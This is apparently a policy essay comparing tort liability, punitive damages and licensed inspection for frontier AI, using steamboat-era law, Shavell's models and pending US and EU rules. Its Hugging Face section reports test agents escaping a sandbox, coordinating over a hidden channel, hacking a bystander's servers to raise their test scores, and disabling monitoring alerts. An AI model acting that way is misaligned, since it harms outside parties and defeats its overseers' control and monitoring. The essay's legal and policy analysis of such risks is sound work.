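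The same thing happens if small accidents are rare. If the $10 billion accident is ten times less likely at each level of spending, awards have to exceed 56 times the harm, or $560 billion, but the company has only $200 billion. Weil's remedy therefore works only if dangerous systems first cause some smaller-scale damage, often enough for developers to expect it.

Even if they do, a company might prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of disaster. Suppose the developer spends $1 billion on precautions and another $400 million on a filter. The filter catches the behaviour that causes the small accidents and cuts their chance to 0.5 percent, but the chance of disaster stays at 0.4 percent. This costs the company $1 billion less than the $3 billion precautions, whatever multiple the court chooses. Worse, the public loses the warning that the small accidents would have given.

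The most serious objection to Weil's plan seems to be that companies would fix a known fault and leave its cause, since that is likely to be easier. Weil's answer is to award the largest punitive damages where avoiding the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. A court that recognized that the filter had left the cause in place could award more, but the full amount would be $640 billion, which the company doesn't have. The plan works best for accidents that are hard to prevent without making the whole system safer. Technical research could help identify these accidents, but a jury would still have to be persuaded.

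### What delay costs in a race

Waiting is one of the most important precautions. Weil wants a developer that sees a one in a million chance of extinction to hold the model back for six months if better safety tools are likely by then. Waiting may need little equipment, but the developer loses sales and rivals can catch up, and those losses belong in x with the other costs.

If the $3 billion precautions also take six weeks, and each week of delay costs the company $300 million, the careful choice costs another $1.8 billion. For that choice to be the cheapest, awards then have to exceed 12.8 times the harm instead of 5.6 times. Competition can therefore more than double the punitive damages needed, even though the danger hasn't changed.

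The company counts the full $1.8 billion as a loss, but some of it is not a loss to society because it only moves to another company. Customers who buy a similar product from a rival lose little. On the figures above, including the smaller accidents, the delay is worthwhile for society unless the real losses to customers and others exceed $1.25 billion. The *New World*'s race for passengers at Benicia was a smaller case of the same problem, since those passengers would have reached their destination on either boat.

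A delay by one company may also do little to postpone the danger. If its rivals are close behind and carry on, one of them will build an equally dangerous model almost as soon as the company would have. Most of the benefit of the delay then has to come from the safety work the company does in the meantime.

Liability would reward that work, since it makes the company's own model less likely to do harm. But the company would not be liable for a disaster caused by a rival, so liability gives no developer a reason to care whether its delay hands the lead to someone more careless. If a rule covers all the competitors, each loses less by waiting, because the others have a reason to wait too. The rule would not influence a developer outside the reach of American courts, or one so far behind that it expected to fail anyway and had little left to lose.

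### When regulation works better

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compares liability with safety rules that companies must meet before an accident. He argues that the choice between them should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

If companies understand their own risks better than officials do, as Weil believes frontier developers do, that is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. On the western rivers, the difference in knowledge favoured regulation by 1852, when inspectors could draw on the Franklin Institute's experiments and many steamboat owners knew little about boilers. Regulation also has an advantage where a company could not pay for the harm it caused, as on the western rivers and in any AI disaster that would bankrupt the developer,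 because a company that must take a precaution before it may operate will take it however little money it has.

Liability gives a company less reason to spend on safety when victims are unlikely to sue, and victims consider only their own costs and what they could recover. In one of Shavell's examples, a $1 precaution would cut the chance of a $100 loss from certainty to 1 percent, but suing costs the victim $200. Nobody sues, so the injurer does nothing and society loses $100. If victims were sure to sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the expected total cost would be $4, counting the precaution, the remaining risk of loss and the occasional lawsuit. A million people who each lose $100 to the same AI-assisted fraud could be in this position, particularly if they can't tell which system was involved.

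Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to check every company. This advantage is smaller when there are only a few companies to check. Under regulation, companies that follow the rules also pay nothing for the harm they still cause, so they may do too much of the activity that causes it.

Weil and his critics disagree mostly about how much weight each of these factors deserves. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, the risk to outsiders. His argument is sound for harms that a developer could pay for. For larger harms, it depends on punitive damages working, and the objections to them are strong enough that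 relying on liability alone would be unwise.

### Using both

A government can use both liability and regulation. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers a regulator that can't tell dangerous companies from safer ones and has to set one standard for all of them. Liability has an advantage here because each company knows its own risk, but it is weaker when a company may escape paying for the harm it causes.

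In a hypothetical example, an accident would do $100 million of harm at chemical plant A and $4.9 billion at chemical plant B. At either plant, the chance of an accident is 1 percent if the owner spends $1 million on safety, and it halves each time spending doubles. Both owners could pay for the harm, but victims successfully sue only a quarter of the time.

| Rule | Plant A spends | Plant B spends | Total cost of precautions and expected harm |
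|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | $1m | $7m | $16m |
| Liability alone | $0.5m | $3.5m | $20m |
| One standard for both plants | $5m | $5m | $20m |
| Liability and a standard of $1m | $1m | $3.5m | $19.5m |

Liability alone makes plant B spend more on safety than plant A, as it should, but each plant spends only half of what it ought to. If a single standard is used instead, the best one is $5 million, which is more than A should spend and less than B should. Either system alone costs society $20 million, and using both costs slightly less. The best standard then drops to $1 million, because liability already makes plant B spend more than that and the standard only affects plant A.

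The gain is small here because plant B still spends too little. If courts quadrupled the damages and the owners could pay them, both plants would spend the right amount and no standard would be needed. If lawsuits were much rarer or the owners much poorer, liability would add nothing and the standard should go back to $5 million. Shavell's result therefore supports combining liability with a standard only when liability itself affects what owners spend.

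Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, companies are unsure how a court will apply the negligence standard, so some take too little care. A safety rule can correct this, and it should again be less demanding than if it were the only protection. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on their paper, found that the proof needed one more assumption, which they call mild. This uncertainty would be large in the first lawsuits over frontier AI, because no court would yet have decided what reasonable care in training a model means.

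Deaths are another reason to use both liability and regulation. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that when damages can't fully compensate the victim, negligence liability alone isn't enough and adding regulation may help. Weil pointed out on AXRP that American awards for a death leave out what the person's life was worth to that person. Developers would therefore pay too little for fatal accidents even if they had unlimited money and every family sued.

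Liability and safety regulation support each other only if a company that meets the safety rules can still be liable. Judge Taft held in *Curran v. Cheeseman* that steamboat owners could be liable even when they had met the rules. Weil wants any AI safety statute to preserve tort claims explicitly, so that judges don't read it as replacing them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that compliance should sometimes end liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty, because the fear of lawsuits can stop firms from doing valuable things. Their argument is stronger where the regulator has good information about which firms are risky. A developer excused from liability for meeting a weak standard would have no legal reason to exceed it.

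## Strict liability applied to frontier AI developers

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no part in the tests, so it was legally a bystander, like the people on the wharf when a steamboat's boiler burst. The break-in is a good case for comparing liability rules because OpenAI admits that its agents did it and can probably pay for the damage.

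OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. It meant to confine them to a sandbox, an isolated test environment, but they reached the public internet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) gives further details from a complaint by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 joined the attack to get data that would raise their test scores. OpenAI had run the tests without the classifiers, or filters, that are supposed to stop high-risk hacking.

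California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

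### What a victim has to prove today

In the United States, an injured outsider's main claim is negligence. The victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the courts compensate. The duty is the easiest of these to show. A California Legislature analysis restates the state's general rule that everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", and van der Merwe and colleagues note that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

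Proving that the developer broke the duty is harder. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares the problem to a road accident. If a driver runs somebody over in an SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts likewise to ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, not whether it should have released a model it poorly understood. A developer that ran those tests would probably owe nothing if a criminal got around the safeguards and used the model for a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

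Weil may be slightly too pessimistic, because following common industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. But radios were cheap and known to work. A victim of an AI system would have to identify a precaution that was just as available, and for many of the risks none exists yet.

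Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts dates this rule to 1 January 2026, six months before the break-in. OpenAI therefore can't argue in a California court that the agents, rather than the company, were responsible. Captain Cannon tried a similar argument about the engineer of the *Louisiana*. But the section still lets a defendant offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, so OpenAI could argue that nobody could have expected the attack.

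That would be a difficult argument to win. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described an imaginary company whose researchers test a model's abilities by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment through a containment flaw and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could plausibly be liable under existing negligence law. The details differ from the Hugging Face case, but the basic failure is the same, and they published the scenario two years earlier.

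The kind of loss could cause more trouble, because courts award damages for injuries and damaged property much more readily than for purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas field at Aliso Canyon recover lost income, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Most of Hugging Face's losses were probably the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems. It could argue that tampering with a server damages property, or use California's anti-hacking statute, which lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking what an intruder did. But that statute covers intruders who act knowingly, and it is unclear whether a company knowingly enters a computer when its agents do so without its knowledge. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Georgetown law professor Paul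 Ohm warns that some hacking laws may be hard to apply because they require proof of intent and Congress wrote them for human offenders.

Product liability would help Hugging Face even less. The victim must show that the AI system is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts have mostly said that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. They also describe product liability as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules, despite its reputation for being strict. In design cases, for example, many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have used a safer design, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. In any case, OpenAI had not sold the experimental models to anybody.

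Courts may soon decide in chatbot cases whether released models are products. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) lists product liability and negligence among the claims brought for teenagers and adults harmed by ChatGPT. Florida sued in June 2026, and its claims explicitly include strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). These suits concern harm to the chatbot's users, but American courts generally let bystanders bring product claims too, so a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would also help outsiders hurt by a released model.

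### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

Weil wants courts to hold frontier AI developers strictly liable, as they do people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably agree, since only a few firms develop frontier AI and the risks may be unusually large, but they expect most judges to be reluctant.

Much depends on how the court defines the activity. If it is "using AI", it is too common to qualify for strict liability. If it is releasing a chatbot that people everywhere use, the comparison with power lines, which the American Law Institute treats as common, weakens Weil's argument. A victim would do better with a narrower definition, such as testing the hacking skills of AI agents that lack the usual filters, on computers from which they might reach the internet. Hardly anybody does that, and the danger is easy to see.

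The narrow definition has a drawback, because an activity is abnormally dangerous only if the danger remains when everyone takes reasonable care. California's complaint describes a flawed test environment, missing safeguards and poor monitoring, which suggests that a careful company could have prevented the attack. A victim who proves more carelessness therefore gives the court less reason to call the activity abnormally dangerous.

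In a suit by four advocacy groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that no reliable method exists for controlling frontier AI systems. The groups are not asking for strict liability, but a plaintiff who did would have to prove roughly this. They also quote a statement Anthropic made to investors two days earlier, that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry can underwrite. That statement will make it hard for Anthropic to argue in court that the possible harm is ordinary.

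Sceptics reply that judges imposed strict liability on blasting and wild animals after everybody had seen the damage they do, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. This reply was stronger before 2026. The four groups list several other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents make it hard to deny that agents can harm outsiders, but they are weak evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. Several American courts accepted *Rylands* only after the Johnstown flood, and judges may wait for something much worse than the Hugging Face attack before accepting Weil's comparison.

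Even then, Hugging Face might recover little, because the Third Restatement's rule covers physical harm and copying data from a server injures nobody. A hospital patient hurt when an agent shut down the emergency room's computers would have a much stronger claim.

Strict liability is usually limited once a dangerous object leaves its maker's control, which could also give developers a bad incentive to give up control of their models. A model that customers reach over the internet stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can monitor it and switch it off. If the developer instead releases an open-weight model, by publishing its learned parameters, anyone can copy and modify it and nobody can recall it. A court that applied the limit mechanically would treat a developer more strictly for keeping control of its model than for releasing it.

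### One break-in under four rules

**Negligence.** If California can prove what it alleges, Hugging Face should be able to show that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI's best arguments would be about the kind of loss and Hugging Face's own security. That security matters because California generally reduces a victim's claim to the extent that the victim's own carelessness caused the injury. It would be hard to blame Hugging Face for a flaw nobody knew about, but perhaps easier to question how it protected its credentials.

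Evidence is the larger difficulty, because OpenAI holds most of it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for the complete records of what the agents did. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July. A company that sues can ask the court to order the release of such records, but it may have to fight for months over what it gets. California alleges that even its subpoenas produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

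Under an 1838-style presumption, Hugging Face would only have to prove that OpenAI's agents broke in and caused the damage. OpenAI would then have to show that neither it nor its staff had been negligent, which it could hardly do without producing the records. Even then it would probably lose, because it had run the tests without the usual filters and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Under Chase's stricter version of the rule, OpenAI would have almost no chance of winning.

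The presumption might work better against frontier developers than it did against steamboat owners, because the computer records of an AI attack can survive and the developer is still in business afterwards.

As Congress wrote them, the 1852 clauses would give Hugging Face nothing, because they protected only passengers. If a modern law extended them to outsiders, the breach clause would make the developer pay for harm caused by a known defect or by breaking a safety rule. The United States has few safety rules for frontier developers to break, so Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI knew of a defect. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. California's phrase "ignored or missed" leaves open whether OpenAI knew, because a company that missed the signs would not have known of the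 defect. A rule based on knowledge also gives companies a reason not to look very hard for defects.

The strict clause of 1852 would apply if somebody responsible for watching the agents had said it was unsafe to go on and a manager had overruled them. California alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, but that is not the same as overruling a specific warning. The clause would also not apply if no warning reached a person. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that can disable its own monitoring presents much the same problem as a steamboat engineer who did not report low water.

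Under strict liability, OpenAI would pay for whatever losses the law recognised. The court would still have to decide how large the losses were and whether the agents had caused them, but it could ignore the test environment, the filters and the missed signs.

On these facts, the first two rules and strict liability would probably all make OpenAI pay something, so the choice mainly affects how long the case takes and how much it costs to prove. The choice would matter much more if OpenAI had been careful. Suppose the filters had been on, outside experts had checked the sandbox, staff had been watching, and an agent had still escaped through a flaw nobody had seen before. Hugging Face would bear the loss under negligence, under the 1852 clauses, and, if OpenAI could prove all this, under the presumption. Only strict liability would make OpenAI pay. Such cases are likely to become more common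 as models get better at finding flaws that people have missed.

### The lawsuits so far

Hugging Face has not sued. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Delangue wanted $100 million worth of computing power instead. Although that would be a large sum for most victims, it is small for a developer in a race. In the earlier invented example, where each week of delay costs the developer $300 million, it would lose that much in less than three days.

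Others have sued, but none of the three suits over escaped agents mainly seeks compensation for a victim. The table includes Florida's chatbot case for comparison.

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Legal basis | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (over ChatGPT) | 1 June | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance | Penalties, court orders, damages, surrender of profits |
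| LASST | 29 September | Anti-hacking law, through the unfair competition law | An order against unauthorised access |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups | 12 November | Unfair competition law | An order against five developers |
| California | 16 November | Unfair competition law, public nuisance | Court orders, penalties, surrender of profits |

A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights or safety of the public as a whole. This type of claim suits California because the state can point to the danger OpenAI's testing creates for everyone with a computer on the internet, and doesn't have to add up Hugging Face's losses. OpenAI told CNBC that LASST's suit is "completely without merit", and told Boone that California appears to be singling it out.

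Penalties and surrendered profits would cost OpenAI money even if no victim sued, which makes up for one of the main weaknesses of the steamboat acts. But like the fines of 1838, the money would not go to the victims, and the amount would not depend on how much harm the agents had done. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would be closer to inspection than to liability, because the judge would have to decide what counts as safe testing and check that OpenAI was doing it, without a staff of inspectors.

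### Whether liability should come first

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Besides harms too large to pay for, they worry that courts move too slowly. Cases can take years or even decades, and most end in settlements, which create no precedent. They also worry that liability restrains a company only as much as the company believes its model is dangerous, so the firms that release models most eagerly may be those that most underestimate the risk.

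Weil answers the first point by asking legislatures to act. If a statute announced strict liability in advance, developers would change their behaviour before any judgment, because they would expect to pay damages. That is a good answer, but it weakens his case for preferring liability to regulation. Negligence law already exists, whereas Weil's plan needs either a new statute or unusually bold judges. If Congress has to act anyway, it could pass safety rules instead.

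He would counter overconfidence with compulsory insurance, so that a more cautious outsider also has to judge the risk. Liability alone does not solve the problem. Isaac Perrin of the *Moselle* kept the steam up even though his own life was at stake, so the prospect of a lawsuit probably would not have stopped him.

Weil is more persuasive about what regulators know. An official deciding how strict a safety rule should be has to estimate the danger before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury estimates it after the way the system failed has revealed something about it. He adds that companies expecting to pay for harm would adopt the obviously worthwhile precautions without being told to. He thinks the most valuable precautions have yet to be invented. A negligence rule gives a company little reason to look for them, because the court will ask only about established ones.

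Both sides accept that liability could slow useful work. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this a bigger danger under strict liability than under negligence. Weil replies that the government can pay directly for the benefits it wants, through grants, tax credits and prizes, and that excusing developers from paying for accidents is a poorly targeted subsidy. He is right about the targeting, since the most dangerous company saves the most. But his argument works in practice only if developers receive the grants, and nobody has designed a subsidy that matches the benefits of a general-purpose model.

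The rules also affect companies' record-keeping differently. Under negligence, a developer that investigates a danger and records what it finds may be creating evidence against itself. LASST's complaint, for example, quotes OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate, count good records in the company's favour, or use strict liability for some risks. Strict liability makes keeping records less risky because fault is no longer in dispute. But Weil's punitive damages would partly undo this, because the jury would set them according to how bad the accident could have been, and the developer's own risk estimates would be the obvious evidence.

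Some people who are worried about AI risk still oppose strict liability. They think it is unfair to hold a company liable when it did everything it could, and that a demanding duty of care would make developers just as cautious. They note that courts have handled technical evidence before, including in a case about chainsaw design. In their view, researchers should work on turning good safety ideas into legal duties, and a company should have to disprove negligence when the victim can't find out what happened inside it.

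The last suggestion is essentially the rule of 1838, and it would solve much of the evidence problem at Hugging Face. The argument about duties is weaker, because legislators can write a demanding duty only once somebody knows what it should require. A chainsaw has an operator and a limited number of ways to go wrong, and engineers know what a guard does. As for fairness, somebody has to bear the loss when a careful developer's agents do damage, and the victim did even less than the developer to cause it.

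A victim also will not sue over $50,000 of damage if the expert evidence needed to prove that the developer's testing was careless would cost $200,000. Reversing the burden of proof helps, but the victim still has to pay experts to answer the developer's. Without strict liability, then, developers may in practice face no liability for modest harms.

### Misuse and missing proof

Under strict liability, a victim still has to show who caused the harm. Steamboat victims had many difficulties in court, but they usually knew which boat had exploded. Everyone knows whose agents broke into Hugging Face, but many victims of AI harms will not know whose system was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of somebody whose bank password a criminal steals with an AI system's help. The victim may never learn that the criminal used AI, let alone who developed it.

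When a criminal deliberately misuses a model, the developer can also argue that the criminal is to blame. Courts generally accept this argument if the developer couldn't have foreseen the misuse. Developers have warned about misuse so often that they will struggle to call it unforeseeable, but judges have some freedom in deciding this. American states disagree about when a gun maker is responsible for a shooting, and Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over shootings in 2005. Weil thinks AI developers deserve less protection. Nobody can build a gun that works for self-defence but not for murder, whereas developers can add safeguards that block many harmful uses of a model and still allow the useful ones.

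Strict liability is harder to apply to open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. Weil thinks the developer could plausibly still be liable if terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon. But he accepts that liability can't cover the indirect effects of releasing a model. If one company's published model helps its rivals catch up, and a leading developer then rushes out a dangerous system to stay ahead, no court would make the first company pay for the harm. He suggests that open models may need some direct regulation for that reason.

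### Bills and promises in Washington

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Applying criminal penalties to the companies would avoid a mistake Congress made in the 1838 steamboat act, when it left owners out of the manslaughter clause.

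The standard of fault may be less demanding than the headlines suggest. Roll Call reports that when Hawley announced his plans shortly beforehand, he said developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. OpenAI may have been reckless if it ignored signs that its agents had escaped, but if it only missed them, it was at most negligent, and a law limited to recklessness would add nothing to Hugging Face's existing claim. Such a law could leave victims worse off if judges read it as replacing state negligence law, so a clause preserving state claims would matter as much as the new liability.

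Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties, whom Congress passed over in 1852, are the right group to help, because customers can partly protect themselves through contracts and by choosing another supplier. Ohm went further at Hawley's hearing and urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

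President Trump and many Republicans in Congress would rather hold back on regulation so that American companies stay ahead of China. On 29 September the White House announced that AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments, including "layers of controls and audits". Trump called them "morally binding". Nobody can sue to enforce a moral obligation, but a victim's lawyer could argue that the commitments are now an industry safety standard, and judges treat a company's failure to follow such a standard as strong evidence of negligence. Without new legislation, lawsuits under existing state law will remain the main way for victims to recover their losses.

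### The European product rule

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts have not settled whether it is one. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove negligence, but must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

The directive makes that proof easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company must then rebut it. The effect is similar to that of the 1838 presumption, except that the company must disprove a defect in the product instead of carelessness by its staff.

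In most cases, companies owe nothing if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could excuse frontier developers for many of the failures that worry Weil most, since he wants liability to make companies find out what nobody yet knows. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity, so it will not cover some open-weight models.

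The EU's Product Liability Directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of personal data files. The developer must also have put the product on the market, and OpenAI's agents were still experimental. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a developer's fault had caused the harm done by its AI system. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A European company attacked by escaped agents would therefore have to rely on its own country's ordinary negligence law.

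## Licensed inspection applied to frontier AI

Hugging Face's legal remedies all apply only after the break-in. Under a system like the one Congress created for steamboats in 1852, OpenAI would have needed an inspector's approval before running its tests. As of December 2026, no government requires this. The European Union can inspect models and restrict their sale. Congress has several proposals before it, but the two with a known text would both let a developer release a model without waiting for a certificate.

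### What inspectors can do now

The European Commission has the strongest powers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August. It can also restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because a provider needs no approval to start selling a model, these powers are closer to the steamboat inspectors' right to inspect boats between yearly tests than to the yearly test itself.

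The Commission may soon use its inspection powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the act. If they are right, the Commission can inspect models that customers use but not experimental models that escape during testing. The 1852 steamboat act similarly left out towboats.

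Government testing of frontier AI is voluntary in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by agreement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests some models before release.

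California and New York rely on disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both states require frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards describing what each model can do and how it might be dangerous. Disclosure lets the public see what a developer has promised, but on Anthropic's account neither state requires outsiders to check regularly that the developer keeps its promise. Anthropic wants a federal law that would require developers to hire independent evaluators regularly.

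### The 1852 system, part by part

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. By early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. The bill would leave inspection to private "independent verification organizations" licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one.

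A new boiler in 1852 had to withstand one and a half times its working pressure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no comparable safety margin. Under the Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.

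This standard compares a model's total benefits with its total expected harm, but it would be more useful to test whether another precaution is worth its cost. In the earlier hypothetical $1 trillion disaster, a developer that spends nothing on precautions leaves $10 billion of expected harm, and one that spends $3 billion leaves $1 billion. If the model's benefits are worth $20 billion, the developer meets the standard without spending anything, although society would be $6 billion better off if it spent the $3 billion. The Under Secretary could narrow this gap through the regulations the bill requires, which set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks.

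Steamboat owners paid the customs collector, who had no say in whether a boat passed inspection. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer retains its own verifier and presumably pays it, since the bill provides no public money for verification. The verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if it loses that independence. A closer copy of the 1852 system would have developers pay into a common fund and let an official choose the verifier.

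The largest difference is that the verifiers do not issue an approval that they could withhold. They report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer has fourteen days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is enough. If the verifier thinks it isn't, the developer can generally keep using the model unless the danger is imminent. A large developer may not operate without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement only lists its owners, offices and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day.

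The bill is stronger on visits between inspections. A verifier can ask for records, staff and systems at any time, and must report within seven days if it decides an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment, for example after an incident. In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Lindsey suggests another model, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who have offices at nuclear plants but answer to administrators elsewhere. That would be affordable because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

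Inspectors can find important problems even in a short visit. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), the evaluation group METR described three weeks of tests by two researchers with deep access to the company's monitoring. They found that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors those runs for all its most capable models. However, the researchers had OpenAI's permission, which a steamboat inspector did not need from an owner.

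Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that shut out its verifier would owe up to $1 million a day. In the earlier example, each week of delay cost the developer $300 million, so a $7 million fine for a week without inspection would hardly discourage it. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in turnover is $1.5 billion. At $1 million a day, the American fine would take about four years to reach that amount. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the developer to comply, which is probably the more serious threat.

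Congress licensed engineers and pilots in 1852 and masters in 1871, so the people who could cause an explosion risked losing their careers. The FRONTIER Act licenses inspectors but none of the developer's staff. The nearest equivalents of a steamboat engineer are probably the people who build test environments, watch the agents and decide when to turn filters off. An examination for them would be hard to write because the field has no settled body of knowledge, and a licence that any competent programmer could get would add only paperwork. The threat of losing a licence might still help, because someone who could lose it for running a hacking test without supervision would have a reason to refuse and could give that reason to their manager.

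Under the 1852 steamboat act, an engineer who failed to report a defect could lose his licence. The FRONTIER Act instead requires the company to report a loss of control over a model, or another critical safety incident, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. The company in the Hugging Face case would have had little to report at first if, as California alleges, it learned of the attack from the victim days later. The bill lets any member of the public, including employees, report an incident confidentially, but it does not protect employees from dismissal. Broadband Breakfast reported that an earlier House draft, from June, included whistleblower protections.

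### Who may block a model, and on what proof

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a fresh finding. A federal court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Until a final order was issued, courts could intervene against a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

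Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. An executive would therefore be at greater risk of prison than a steamboat owner was under the 1838 manslaughter clause.

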